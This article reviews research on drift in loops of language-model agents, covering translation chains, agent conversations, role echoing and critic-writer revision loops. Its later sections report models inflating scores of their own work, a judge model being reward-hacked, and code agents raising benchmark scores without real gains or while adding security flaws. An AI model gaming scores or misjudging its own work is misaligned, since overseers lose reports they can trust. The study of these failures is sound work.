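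If that is right, the relevant factor in a two-agent loop is how well each agent handles the form of the text it receives. The same might apply to a loop that converts a document between prose and an unusual data format, but these experiments didn't test that.

They also tried longer routes. In one setting, each iteration translated the text into French and Thai, in random order, and then back into English, with Llama or Mistral chosen at random for each translation. After ten iterations, the original supported only 6.3% of the claims. With Chinese and German added to the route, the figure was 5.4%. Both settings ended at 4% after 100 iterations.

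The longer route looks slightly worse, but it made five translations per iteration instead of three, so after ten iterations it had made 50 translations and the shorter route 30. Both scores were also close to their final level by then, which leaves little room for a difference. The experiment shows that nearly all of the damage can occur within ten iterations, but it provides much weaker evidence that a variety of languages makes each translation worse.

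### Prompts and temperature

If freedom to change the text causes drift, stricter instructions should reduce it. Mohamed and colleagues compared three prompts on 30 news articles. The simplest just asked for a translation. The standard one told the model it was a translation expert and should preserve all the original meaning. The strictest also prohibited adding, omitting or modifying any detail and asked the model to keep the tone and style. Each stricter prompt preserved more of the original, but none prevented the loss entirely.

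*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of 576 simulations of social behaviour with language models, reports a cleaner test of a single phrase. It argues that the researchers' own instructions produced many of the reported results. One case study repeats a 2025 telephone game by Liu and colleagues, in which the agents had to pass on a message "as accurately as possible". The replication ran that version, one without the phrase, and one that told the agents to be as inaccurate as possible. Each condition used 20 starting texts, five runs per text and 15 transmissions, all with GPT-3.5.

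Similarity to the original fell faster without the request for accuracy. The estimated difference was 0.011. The analysis suggests that this is the additional loss per transmission, in which case the gap would reach about 0.16 after 15 transmissions. That is a substantial effect for a four-word request, although it's hard to translate into a number of lost facts.

Agents given no instruction about accuracy did not differ statistically significantly from agents told to be inaccurate (p = 0.079). This result can't establish that the two conditions are equivalent, though the model may be about as inaccurate by default as when it is told to be. The estimated difference was 0.044 with a standard error of about 0.025, so the data are also compatible with a large gap.

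*The PIMMUR Principles* treats the request for accuracy as a flaw because it makes the agents a poor model of how people spread rumours. But the same finding is useful to developers whose loops are meant to do a job rather than imitate people. They can include the phrase in both agents' prompts with almost no effort, and they have little reason to leave it out of the prompt for any agent whose job is to pass on information.

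Temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens, has a similar effect. Mohamed and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B repeatedly translate 30 news articles into French and back at five temperatures between nearly 0 and 1. At nearly 0, the factual score dropped slightly in the first two iterations and then stayed level. At 1, it fell fastest and kept falling.

One article concerned UEFA, the governing body of European football. After 100 iterations, the texts described the events as follows.

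| Temperature | Why UEFA acted against the English and Irish football associations |
|---|---|
| Nearly 0 | Their national anthems were booed |
| 0.25 | Their national anthems were booed |
| 0.5 | Their national anthems were insulted |
| 0.75 | Their national anthems were deemed offensive |
| 1 | Unspecified incidents before the match |

The version at temperature 0.75 is probably the most harmful, because it blames the anthems instead of the crowd. The version at 1 is vaguer but not false. The exact order is not very reliable, since it comes from a single article with one output per temperature.

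The score probably stays stable at a temperature near 0 because a model that almost always picks the most probable token gives nearly the same translation of the same text every time. Once a trip into French and back returns exactly the English text that went in, every later trip will return it again. A low temperature therefore stops further drift but keeps any mistakes made in the first iterations. This stability also depends on the replace rule. If the state includes a growing transcript, the input differs at every call, and the loop may never repeat itself even at a temperature of 0.

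Perez and colleagues found a compatible pattern with Llama3-8B, in which a higher temperature strengthened the attractors in the rephrase and take-inspiration tasks but not in the continue task. They suggest that a high temperature loosens the constraints of strict tasks but has less effect on open tasks, which have few constraints. This means lowering the temperature is most likely to help developers when the task already requires the agents to stay close to the text.

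### Paraphrases that settle and paraphrases that alternate

"Settled" is less precise than it sounds. Tacheny's bounded paraphrase loop is a good example because he published almost every version. In that loop, DeepSeek-R1 8B rewrote one sentence about music 50 times at a temperature of 0.8.

To decide whether the loop had settled, he looked for clusters, which are stretches of the run where successive versions were similar and all stayed within a set distance of the stretch's average. The run had five clusters when that distance was small, two when it was medium (one up to version 18 and the other from version 21 on), and one when it was large. He interprets this as convergence at several resolutions. It also means that whether the loop was still changing after 20 rewrites depends on how small a change counts.

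The text was still changing. The original sentence has 11 words and does not mention emotion. A "universal language" appears in version 18 and a "shared emotional vocabulary" in version 20. Most versions after that mention feelings, and the last one has 27 words.

The early versions also show a regularity that the cluster analysis didn't pick up.

| Version | What music has | What it does |
|---|---|---|
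| 3 | an extraordinary power | bridge cultural divides |
| 4 | a remarkable ability | transcend cultural boundaries |
| 5 | a remarkable power | bridge cultural divides |
| 6 | an extraordinary ability | transcend cultural boundaries |
| 7 | a unique power | bridge cultural divides |
| 8 | a profound ability | transcend cultural boundaries |

The same alternation between bridging divides and transcending boundaries continues up to version 13 and returns from version 18 to version 24. Tacheny reports no oscillation, which is correct by his definition, because he required the loop to move between separate clusters and these two phrasings are too similar to count as separate. But the alternation closely resembles the two-step cycles Wang and colleagues found in repeated paraphrasing. An obvious explanation is that the model tends to express the idea in one of two ways, and an instruction to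 rewrite the sentence rules out the one it has just been given.

If two agents had shared this work, one would have written about bridges in every cycle and the other about boundaries. Each would have seemed to undo the other's edit, even though both had the same instruction and the same preferences. A developer who saw this in the log might conclude that the agents disagreed and add a third to settle it. It would be better to let an agent return the text unchanged if it finds nothing to improve.

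In his other loop, he used the same model and starting sentence but prompted the model to summarise the text in one sentence and then negate its main idea in an abstract way. Similarity between successive versions mostly ranged from 0.2 to 0.6, far lower than in the paraphrase loop. Similarity to the original stayed mostly below 0.2, and no clusters formed at any resolution.

If each negation had been perfect, the loop would have returned to the original meaning every second step. It didn't, presumably because a sentence has many possible negations and each summary discards some of the information needed to get back. The same thing could happen to two agents arguing opposite sides of a question if each sees only a summary of the other's latest argument. However, Tacheny ran each loop from a single starting sentence, so the contrast shows what a prompt can do but not how reliably.

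### Chains that mix two models

Most of these results come from one model repeatedly fed its own output. That matches a loop between two agents only if both run on the same model with the same instruction. The table shows which experiments went beyond this setup.

| Experiment | Models within one chain |
|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues, main experiment | One |
| Perez and colleagues, additional experiment | Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B |
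| Mohamed and colleagues, translation through six languages | One |
| Mohamed and colleagues, translation through French or Thai | Llama and Mistral, at random for each translation |
| Mohamed and colleagues, longer routes | Two or three, at random for each translation |
| Mohamed and colleagues, rephrasing | One, two or three |
| *The PIMMUR Principles*, telephone game | One |
| Tacheny, paraphrase and negation | One |

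In the linear model, a pair of agents settles somewhere between the levels that each would reach alone. Perez and colleagues often, but not always, found this when they combined Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B. The exceptions could be noise in the estimates, or one model's output could prompt behaviour in the other that the second model's own texts never would. Testing each model alone would miss that behaviour.

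Factual accuracy seems to follow a different pattern. When Mohamed and colleagues mixed Llama and Mistral in translations through Thai, accuracy fell at an average rate of 0.035. Llama alone had a rate of 0.018 and Mistral alone 0.038, so the pair did almost as badly as its weaker member. Through French, the pair did slightly worse than either model alone, although after rounding its rate is the same as Mistral's. (Because the choice was random, about half of the iterations used the same model in both directions.)

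A plausible reason for the difference is that an agent can tone down an overly cheerful text without knowing what the original was like, but it can't restore a fact that its partner removed. If the partner turns a lorry driver into a bus, nothing in the text the agent receives mentions the driver. Factual errors from both agents therefore accumulate. A strong model can add fewer errors of its own, but under a replace rule it can't repair those of a weak partner.

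Adding a third model had opposite effects in two tasks. In translation through French and Thai, adding Gemma-2-9B raised the share of supported claims after ten iterations from 6.3% to 7.5%. Mohamed and colleagues suspect this is because Gemma is somewhat larger than the other two models, Llama and Mistral. In rephrasing, the three-model chain lost wording and facts faster than the pair, which lost them faster than either Llama or Mistral alone. Gemma's size can't explain both results. Perhaps each model rewords a text towards its own style, so a text passed among several models never reaches a form that all of them would leave unchanged. This is a guess, and the rephrasing experiment used only 30 articles.

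None of these chains used a model near the current state of the art. Even the 2026 replication used GPT-3.5, and the translation experiments used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Better models probably lose fewer facts per rewrite. Consistent with this, the weakest attractors in the study by Perez and colleagues belonged to GPT-4o-mini, the newest of the six models, and to the larger Llama 3. But a lower loss per rewrite only delays the damage, unless the loss reaches zero or something restores the missing information. The exact percentages shouldn't be applied to newer models.

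### When the text contains a rule

The texts in these experiments were descriptions. Agents also pass each other instructions, and a small change to an instruction can matter more than a large change to a description. In this invented example, a manager agent and a worker agent are preparing a message to customers, and each restates the task when it hands over the work.

| Handover | Wording of the rule |
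|---|---|
| Original | Do not send anything to customers until the legal team has approved the final wording. |
| 1 | Get the legal team's approval for the wording before sending. |
| 2 | Have the legal team review the message as part of preparing it. |
| 3 | The message has been prepared with input from the legal team and is ready for customers. |

The first restatement is fair, although it omits that the approval must cover the final wording. The second turns approval into review. The third turns an obligation into a statement about the past, so a worker that receives it has no reason to wait for anyone. All four sentences are about a legal team, a message and customers, so their embeddings might well be close. A person who compared only neighbouring versions could also accept each step as a reasonable summary.

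Real outputs contain the same kinds of change. In the UEFA article, booing became unspecified incidents, and in the lorry article, the value of a car became a fine. A reader may tolerate this vagueness in a news item, but a prohibition stops working once it no longer specifies what is forbidden.

A rule like this is also worse suited to averaging than a score such as positivity, because it either still applies or it doesn't. Suppose that each handover preserves it with a probability of 98% and that no agent can reconstruct it once it is gone. After ten cycles, which contain 20 handovers, the chance that it still applies is

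$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67.$$

If each handover independently has a 95% chance of keeping the text accurate, the chance that it is still accurate after 20 handovers is 36%. Instructing the models to be accurate raises the chance for each handover, but the overall chance still falls with every cycle.

Alternatively, the software can copy the rule's original wording into every call, so that the agents don't restate it and its wording can't change at a handover. An agent may still misread or ignore the rule, but the mistake affects only that call and does not become the next agent's version of the task.

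## How do two agents drift in open conversation?

In a conversation, each agent has a role, such as customer or manager, and sees a transcript that grows with every message. The role, the subject or the tone can drift, since there is no original text to preserve. A conversation might still seem safer than a game of telephone, because the software usually repeats the role instruction at the top of every call, while in telephone the original text disappears after the first rewrite.

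The instruction becomes a smaller share of what an agent sees as the conversation grows. If the instruction has 300 words and each message has 100, its share is three quarters after the first message, 23% after ten messages and 13% after twenty. Models wrote all the rest. A person in place of one of the agents would keep bringing in facts and wishes from outside the transcript, and would probably object if a customer started talking like hotel staff.

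### A night of congratulations

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes such a conversation in a very small but real business. In the project's second phase, an agent named Claudius ran snack shops in Anthropic's offices. A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive. It set sales targets, and Claudius had to report to it in a chat channel. Both ran on the same underlying model. Staff sometimes found in the morning that the two had been chatting all night and that the conversation had turned to "eternal transcendence".

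Anthropic published one message from each agent. Cash's message announces "ETERNAL TRANSCENDENCE INFINITE COMPLETE" and an "ULTIMATE FINAL ACHIEVEMENT", which was $527 and an infinite pipeline after almost 13 hours. Claudius's reply contains the first phrase three times and the words "ultimate final" five times. It takes only a few steps for a phrase to come back stronger like this:

1. Cash writes the phrase once.
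2. The software adds the message to Claudius's transcript, where it is the newest text and comes from a superior.
3. Claudius's model generates a reply that fits this transcript, so it repeats the phrase and adds praise.
4. The software adds the reply to Cash's transcript, which now contains the phrase four times, from both speakers.
5. Cash's model generates a reply that fits that transcript.

By then, a sober message about snack prices would fit the conversation less well than more praise would. Neither agent needs to start with a strong tendency toward mysticism for this to happen. If each reply matches the intensity of the last one and adds a little, the tone grows more intense every cycle. In the linear model, this corresponds to a gain of 1 and a small push.

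This is an anecdote, and Anthropic doesn't report how many nights went this way or how the conversations began. But the agents had customers, targets and tools, so they had plenty to discuss. Cash also usually agreed with Claudius about business, approving its requests for generous treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. More forceful prompts eventually stopped the nightly rambling.

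### Customers who talk like hotels

Drifting out of a role can be worse than drifting off topic, because an agent may be acting on someone's behalf. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) looked for what they call echoing, in which an agent abandons its assigned identity and takes on its partner's.

In three of the four domains, a customer agent negotiated with a seller over a hotel room, a car or industrial supplies. The fourth was a medical consultation between a patient and a doctor. The researchers paired 22 customer models with each of three sellers, for 66 configurations, and ran more than 2,500 conversations. The agents could see each other's messages but not each other's instructions or tools. One hotel customer, for example, had to get a king-size bed and Wi-Fi for at most $150 and scored a point for every dollar it saved. A conversation ended when the task was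 complete or each agent had taken 12 turns.

In one case, a customer agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the name Smith to a hotel agent running on GPT-5. The hotel agent confirmed the booking with "You're all set, Mr. Smith!" The customer agent replied "You are all set, Mr. Smith!", repeated the booking details and said it looked forward to welcoming the hotel agent to the hotel.

That slip came after the deal and cost nothing. In a car sale, the seller asked for $35,500 plus $500 for a backup camera. The customer, talking like a dealer, offered to include the camera and keep the total at $35,000. The seller accepted, which saved the customer $1,000. An agent that echoes has lost its role, which makes the outcome unreliable but not always worse for its client.

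To detect echoing, Shekkizhar and colleagues had GPT-4o read each whole conversation, decide whether either agent had taken on the other's language or perspective, and identify the first message where this happened. They judged only the 93% of conversations that ended in a completed task, so a developer who tracked only completed bookings would have missed the echoing.

| Customer or patient model | Three sales domains | Medical consultation |
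|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73% | 15–18% (range for Gemini 2.5 models) |
| GPT-4o | 17–58% | None |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13% | None |
| GPT-5 | 2–10% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% on average | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.1% on average | None |

GPT-4o echoed in 58% of car sales but 17% of supply negotiations, so a test in one domain doesn't reliably predict behavior in another. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that the doctor's authority helps the patient agent stay in its role. The smaller Llama model's results don't fit that explanation, since it echoed far more often as a patient than as a customer.

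The measured rate of echoing depends on which model judges the conversations. On one sample, GPT-4o flagged echoing in 28% of conversations and GPT-4.1 in 46%. The true rate is probably closer to GPT-4o's figure, because human reviewers in the same study rejected about 13% of its positive verdicts and found few cases it had missed. Shekkizhar and colleagues instead take the gap between the judges as a sign that their reported rates may be too low.

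On average, echoing began at turn 7.6, and the conversations that contained it lasted 9.6 turns. This is consistent with an instruction that loses influence as the transcript grows. But echoing also tended to begin near the end, when the agents were closing the deal and a customer could easily pick up stock phrases of confirmation and thanks. Postponing the deal to turn 20 would help separate the two explanations.

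### Reasoning, reminders and a role field

Reasoning models, which generate a stretch of working before they answer, echoed only slightly less often, in 32.8% of conversations compared with 37.7% for models without reasoning. The rate was nearly the same at low, medium and high reasoning effort (32.7%, 32.8% and 32.9%). The reasoning rarely included a check of which party the agent represented. One customer agent running on o3 wrote "As a customer agent" in its reasoning, but then produced a supplier's proposal with prices and delivery terms.

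Stricter prompts also had a limited effect. The simplest prompt called the model "a customer agent", which is close to "customer service agent", and told it to book a room on behalf of a human. A message such as "I've saved that offer for you" might be meant for that human, although only the hotel would receive it. The strictest prompt told the agent that it represented only the customer's interests and wasn't responsible for the hotel's revenue. Gemini 2.5 Flash still echoed in at least 64% of conversations under every prompt, so unclear wording can't fully explain the echoing.

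The most effective remedy was to require two fields in each reply, one for the agent's role and one for the message, and to pass only the message to the partner. Echoing fell to 9% across 24 configurations with GPT and Claude Sonnet models. That figure isn't comparable with the worst model's 70%, because Shekkizhar and colleagues left out the Gemini models, which had trouble combining this format with tools. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 had low rates even without the format.

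Another remedy backfired. Every few turns, the software added an agent's role instruction to the end of that agent's latest message in the transcript, and agents began to write the reminder themselves. One customer agent confirmed a reservation as if it worked for the hotel, asked if it could help with anything else, and added the heading "Internal reassertion of my identity instruction" and the sentence "You are a customer agent."

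Both remedies repeat the role, but in different places. A role field makes the agent state its role just before it writes the message. The reminder sat at the end of an old message, where it became more text to imitate. Developers who want to remind an agent of its role should probably do so in the instructions rather than in the agents' past messages.

### A model in conversation with itself

The drift is easier to see when the agents have no task. The system card for Claude Opus 4, a report Anthropic released with the model in May 2025, describes 200 conversations between two copies of the model. Each lasted 30 turns and began with a prompt such as "You have complete freedom".

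In 90 to 100% of these conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They moved on to effusive thanks and then to spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had turned to themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or nearly empty messages. Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor.

The word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, 96 times on average. One spiral emoji averaged 15 uses per transcript, but a single transcript contained 2,725, about 91% of all its uses in the 200 conversations, so the average does not represent a typical transcript.

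When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had usually discussed consciousness and thanked each other but had not reached the spiritual stage. This suggests that reaching that stage depended on the software prompting them for another message after both had finished. This prompting can't be the only cause, because the same state appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, in which the model had a specific task or role.

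Anthropic later repeated the experiment with newer models. The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model, and Anthropic classified how they ended.

| Model | A common ending | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Ecstatic affirmations and cosmic symbols | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
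| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish | 55% |

Spiritual bliss disappeared from the 4.5 generation onwards, but the conversations still broke down. In one Mythos Preview transcript, an instance promised to send no more symbols, the other thanked it, and the next message was a turtle emoji. Some pairs began by inventing a small task or question to pursue together, but this structure faded within a few turns. A monitor that looked only for Sanskrit and spirals would have missed these failures.

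Models from other developers drift in different ways. The forum post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* reports 30-turn conversations with five opening prompts per model. GPT-5.2 designed procedures and kept refining them. Even when the conversation began with climbing, its two copies ended up sending each other "Grades are local." Five conversations per model is a small sample, and a commenter questions whether the Claude Opus 4.5 runs used the stated system prompt. The post is still fairly convincing evidence that drift is not peculiar to Claude.

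### Pairs of different models

A model's habits also affect a partner that doesn't share them. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, compared debates between copies of one model with debates between different models, covering 20 controversial topics and usually running for 20 turns. After correcting the embeddings for topic, they found that each model's debates with itself moved towards their own region of the embedding space. This also happened when the agents had no side to defend, and runs with different random seeds ended in similar places.

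One of their statistics is weaker than it looks. For each model A, they divide the mean squared distance between its final messages and those of the nearest other model, B, by the spread of A's own. They treat a value above 1 as a sign of separation. But if $W_A$ and $W_B$ are the two spreads and $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ the two centres, the score works out as

$$S = \frac{W_A + W_B + \lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2}{W_A},$$

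which can't be below 1. Two models with identical sets of endings would score 2, and half of the models scored less than that. The repeated runs are better evidence that the regions are real.

In mixed pairs, each model tended to move towards its partner's region, but Claude Haiku 4.5 moved its partners more than they moved it, and GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to move. Haiku's partners picked up its habit of commenting on the discussion itself. That matches Anthropic's system card, which reports that the conversation itself was the main topic in half of Haiku 4.5's exchanges with a copy of itself.

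In the linear model, this would be a weighted average with most of the weight on Haiku. If a developer pairs an easily influenced agent with one that resists influence, the conversation will therefore probably take on mainly the second agent's habits, even if both have equally strict instructions.

### Training, imitation or a missing person

This drift has three common explanations: training makes models agreeable and helpful, models imitate whatever is in their context, and nothing from outside interrupts them. All three could be true at once, and the evidence relates to different parts of the problem.

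Training is the most plausible explanation for where a conversation ends up. *SPASM* (2026) hypothesizes that models learn to be assistants and get little practice at being realistic users, so an agent playing a client slides back into giving help. The results on echoing seem to support this, because customers echoed more often than sellers. But Shekkizhar and colleagues tested 22 customer models against only three sellers, which they describe as low-echoing models, so the comparison favoured the sellers. A fairer test would put each model in both roles.

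Better evidence comes from OLMo, a model whose developers released versions from different stages of training. The forum post on attractor states describes conversations between copies of these versions. Late in the stage that trains the model on example answers, all five conversations got stuck in word-for-word loops. After a further stage based on preferences between answers, the conversations included programming tutorials and fantasy fiction. Late in reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, four of five ended in brief, meditative messages. The sample is tiny, but it's hard to explain these differences by anything except training.

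Training seems to give each model a set of habits. Agreeableness is a common one, but none of this evidence shows that it in particular causes the drift. Anthropic suspects that training for helpfulness caused many of the problems in its shops, and such training may well explain why Cash approved so many requests. It explains less well why GPT-5.2 kept producing procedures. Even when a prompt forbade GPT-5.2 to design frameworks, decision trees and the like, it had built a branching decision scheme by turn 22.

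Imitation explains why the habits build up. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) ran 50 conversations, each from a different opening sentence, for 25 full cycles. In 35 of them, both models began repeating each other's last output and usually continued until the end. A model that was only being agreeable would have no need to repeat a message word for word. The agents that copied the reminder about their own role also fit this explanation, because they treated the reminder as a pattern to copy even though it was useful only as an instruction.

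Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* attributes the drift to both imitation and training. In this account, Claude has a slight spiritual bias that is almost invisible in a single answer but grows as each output builds on the last, much as an image model can turn a picture into a caricature by copying it repeatedly. This is the same mechanism as a small push with a gain near 1. The account explains the escalation well, but nobody seems to have measured the initial bias and used it to predict how the conversation ends.

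A related hypothesis is that the model's attention to its instructions fades as the transcript grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) summarises earlier work in which models departed noticeably from their instructions within eight rounds. The onset of echoing around turn 7 or 8 is weak support for this hypothesis, because many of the deals were closing at about that time.

The lack of outside input is the hardest explanation to assess. In its favour, Anthropic notes that models talking to copies of themselves lack direction when they have no external objective. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured how far a model's internal activity moved away from its usual assistant persona, using 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each domain. It moved far in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI, but only slightly in coding and writing, possibly because a concrete task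 gives the model something to return to.

Yet the customers in the echoing experiments had a concrete task and kept receiving new information, since the sellers could look up rooms and prices that the customers couldn't see. But the sellers didn't correct them. When the car buyer started talking like a dealer, the seller called it a great deal and began the paperwork. A human seller would presumably have asked what was going on.

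The drift is therefore more likely to come from a lack of objections than from a lack of new facts. None of these experiments tested this directly by replacing one agent with a person and keeping everything else the same. The forum post describes a substitute test in which one copy of Grok played a user. This simulated user complained of boredom at work, asked for help with a spreadsheet and later brought up new subjects such as fantasy football and video games. It never objected to the tone, and several turns later both copies were writing in capital letters and strings of emoji.

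## Does a critic correct the writer's errors or add to them?

A critic's job is to object, which the partners in the open conversations rarely did. But an objection only helps if it is right. The critic in the haiku loop objected to a line that already had the correct number of syllables, and the writer changed it.

A critic improves a text only if it detects errors that the writer misses and the resulting revision removes more errors than it introduces. The second condition is easy to overlook because the loop's log lists the errors the critic found but not the ones the writer added while revising.

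### The balance of errors

Suppose that a draft has 10 errors. In each cycle the two agents remove a fraction $c$ of the errors present, and the revision adds $n$ new ones. The number of errors then follows

$$E_{t+1} = (1-c)\,E_t + n.$$

This is the linear model again, with a gain of $1-c$ and a push of $n$, so the error count tends to $n/c$. With $c = 0.3$ and $n = 1$, it falls to 8 after one cycle and 6.6 after two, then settles near 3.3. It never reaches zero because each cycle removes fewer errors as the draft improves but adds the same number.

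The fraction $c$ depends on both agents. If the critic detects half of the errors and the writer fixes 60% of those, $c$ is 0.3. False alarms count toward $n$ when the writer acts on them and damages a correct passage.

The same loop can improve a bad draft and damage a good one. A draft that starts with two errors would have 2.4 after one cycle and also end up near 3.3.

So far every error has been equally easy to detect. Now suppose that neither agent can detect four of the ten errors, and that the loop removes half of the detectable ones in each cycle. Each cycle also adds an average of 0.6 detectable errors and 0.4 undetectable ones.

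| Cycle | Errors if all are detectable | Detectable errors | Undetectable errors | Total with blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 5.6 | 1.8 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 1.4 | 6.0 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 1.2 | 8.0 | 9.2 |

Both versions have 8 errors after the first cycle, so a one-cycle test wouldn't distinguish them. After ten cycles, the critic with blind spots could find only about one error in a text with nine. Its verdict would have become more favorable throughout, although the text had been getting worse since the third cycle.

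### Models that grade their own work

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, found a similar pattern in six models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini. In their main task, each model translated 100 sentences from each of four languages into English, listed the errors in its own translation and revised it, for up to ten cycles. A minor error cost one point and a major error five, so scores ran from 0 down to −25. They define self-bias as the average amount by which a model's score $\hat\theta_i$ exceeds the true score $\theta_i$:

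$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat\theta_i - \theta_i).$$

Most of the experiment used an automatic comparison with a reference translation in place of the true score. For three models, a graduate student also rated 50 translations from Yoruba before and after the ten cycles.

| Model | Self-bias before revision | Self-bias after ten cycles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
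| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The student found no measurable improvement in the translations, so the growth in bias came from the models giving higher scores to work of about the same quality.

One sentence was about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer were. GPT-4 first translated this as "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", and both GPT-4 and the human rater scored the translation −11. After two revisions, it read "four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes". The human rater still gave it −11, but GPT-4 gave it a perfect score.

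Some of this growth probably comes from the rule for accepting revisions. The loop kept a revision only if the model's own score rose, so the score could never fall, and a draft that the model overrated by chance would tend to stay. In another experiment that supports this reading, Xu and colleagues had models choose the best of several candidate translations without revising any. The bias of the chosen translation grew with the number of candidates, from 8.8 with one candidate to 20.9 with 32 for Llama 2 7B. A loop that keeps its highest-scoring draft will therefore tend to keep one that the critic overrates.

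Revision still made the translations more fluent. It also helped when a text had to include about 30 given concepts, since a missing word is much easier to detect than a mistranslated one. GPT-3.5's coverage of those concepts rose from roughly 2% to 20% in five cycles, then stalled.

### A judge that has seen the earlier drafts

Translation from Yoruba is a hard test because a model may not know the language well enough to judge. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) used a more familiar task, editing 23 college application essays. In each of five cycles, a judge commented on the essay and scored it from 1 to 10, and an author then revised it. The same model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, filled both roles. Three people with a background in the humanities then rated every version by the same criteria, and nobody rated two versions from the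 same run.

With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose and then levelled off, while the human ratings fell in the last cycle, except those for grammar and punctuation, which kept improving. GPT-4's scores were also too high, but the human ratings in its runs rose in the later cycles.

Pan and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that a score improves without the quality it is supposed to measure. They suspect that the author and the judge share blind spots because they are the same model. But one of their controls suggests that this can't be the whole explanation. When the same model scored each essay separately, without the history of the loop, its scores stayed close to the human ones. If shared blind spots were enough, this judge should have overrated the essays too.

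The judge in the loop had also seen its earlier comments and the revisions that followed them. It may have given the author credit for following its advice, whether or not the advice was good. This is a guess, but it fits another result. When the author and judge saw the same number of earlier versions, the judge's scores clearly exceeded the human ratings, and the gap was larger with three earlier versions than with one. When they saw different numbers of versions, the gap was not statistically significant. With only 23 essays in each setting, this doesn't establish that showing them different numbers of versions solves the problem.

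A developer can apply the control by scoring each draft in a separate call that contains only the criteria and the current text. This won't help if the critic can't do the task. GPT-4, for example, overrated its Yoruba translations by 8 points before any revision.

Both experiments used models that are now several generations old. A more recent parallel comes from agents that repeatedly optimise code. *SpecBench* (2026) includes an earlier study in which 73.8% of the optimisations on one benchmark and 46.8% on another raised the score the agent was working towards without improving performance on the real task. The agents' feedback came from running the code, so an automatic test can have the same weakness as a model acting as judge if the writer can satisfy it without doing the job.

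### Ten rounds of changes to secure programs

Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with ten C and Java programs for security-critical jobs such as password storage. They used several tools and expert review to verify that none contained a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit. GPT-4o then revised each program ten times in a row under each of four kinds of prompt, without a separate critic, which produced 400 versions. After each round, the researchers searched the code for flaws by hand and with static analysis (software that inspects code without running it).

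The average program had 2.1 flaws in the first rounds, 4.7 in rounds 3 to 7, and 6.2 in rounds 8 to 10. The prompt made a large difference.

| What the prompt asked for | Flaws found | Critical flaws |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 158 | 29 |
| Faster or more efficient code | 124 | 37 |
| Unspecified improvement | 67 | 14 |
| Better security | 38 | 7 |

In one chain, the model had to make a memory-allocation function more efficient. In the first round, it removed the check that kept data within its allotted space. The prompt mentioned speed, and the check took time to run. By the seventh round, the model had written its own memory manager with several serious flaws.

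Even the security prompts introduced flaws. The code became more secure on balance in 27% of the rounds that used them, mostly in the first three rounds. In later rounds, the model offset these gains with subtler mistakes, such as replacing standard encryption functions with its own.

Since the programs started with no known flaws, the count could only stay at zero or rise. The experiment therefore mainly measures how many errors revision adds and gives little evidence about whether the same prompts would improve average code. The averages suggest that the accumulation slowed, although Shukla and colleagues describe it as accelerating. The count rose by about 0.7 flaws per round between the early and middle rounds and by about 0.4 between the middle and late ones. The error balance reproduces these averages fairly well if each round adds 1.5 flaws and removes a fifth of those present, in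 which case the count would level off at 7.5, but many other curves would also fit three averages.

The best-known figure from this work is a 37.6% increase in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds. It appears in the abstract but not in the results, and its baseline is unclear because the original programs had no known vulnerabilities. The vulnerability counts by round and by prompt are more informative.

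A later experiment with the same model had more mixed results. In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) ran 96 ten-round chains with GPT-4o, and 43.7% of them ended with more flaws than they started with. Explicit security prompts lowered this to 28.6%. Most chains did not get worse by this count, but a developer who ran only one would have had little basis for predicting whether it would get worse.

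### Stereotypes passed between agents

A bias can also pass from one agent to another when neither is assigned to criticise. In *The Social Cost of Intelligence*, Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave groups of four agents multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. The questions never included enough information to settle the answer, so the correct choice was always "unknown", and the other two options were stereotypes. The agents first answered alone, then saw each other's answers and reasons for up to four rounds. They had instructions to cooperate, debate or compete.

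The table shows how often the final answers on one of three benchmarks were free of stereotypes when the agents did not represent any social group. The baseline is a single agent using the same model.

| Model | One agent | Four cooperating | Four debating | Four competing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 93.1% | 93.1% | 92.8% | 86.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.0% | 59.6% | 64.1% | 53.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.8% | 39.4% | 43.3% | 38.6% |

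Across all benchmarks, models and settings, the groups did worse than the single agent in 79 of 81 comparisons, the same in one and slightly better in one. The largest drops came when agents represented conflicting social groups and competed. In that setting, GPT-4.1-mini's score fell from 86.4% to 26.7% on the same benchmark.

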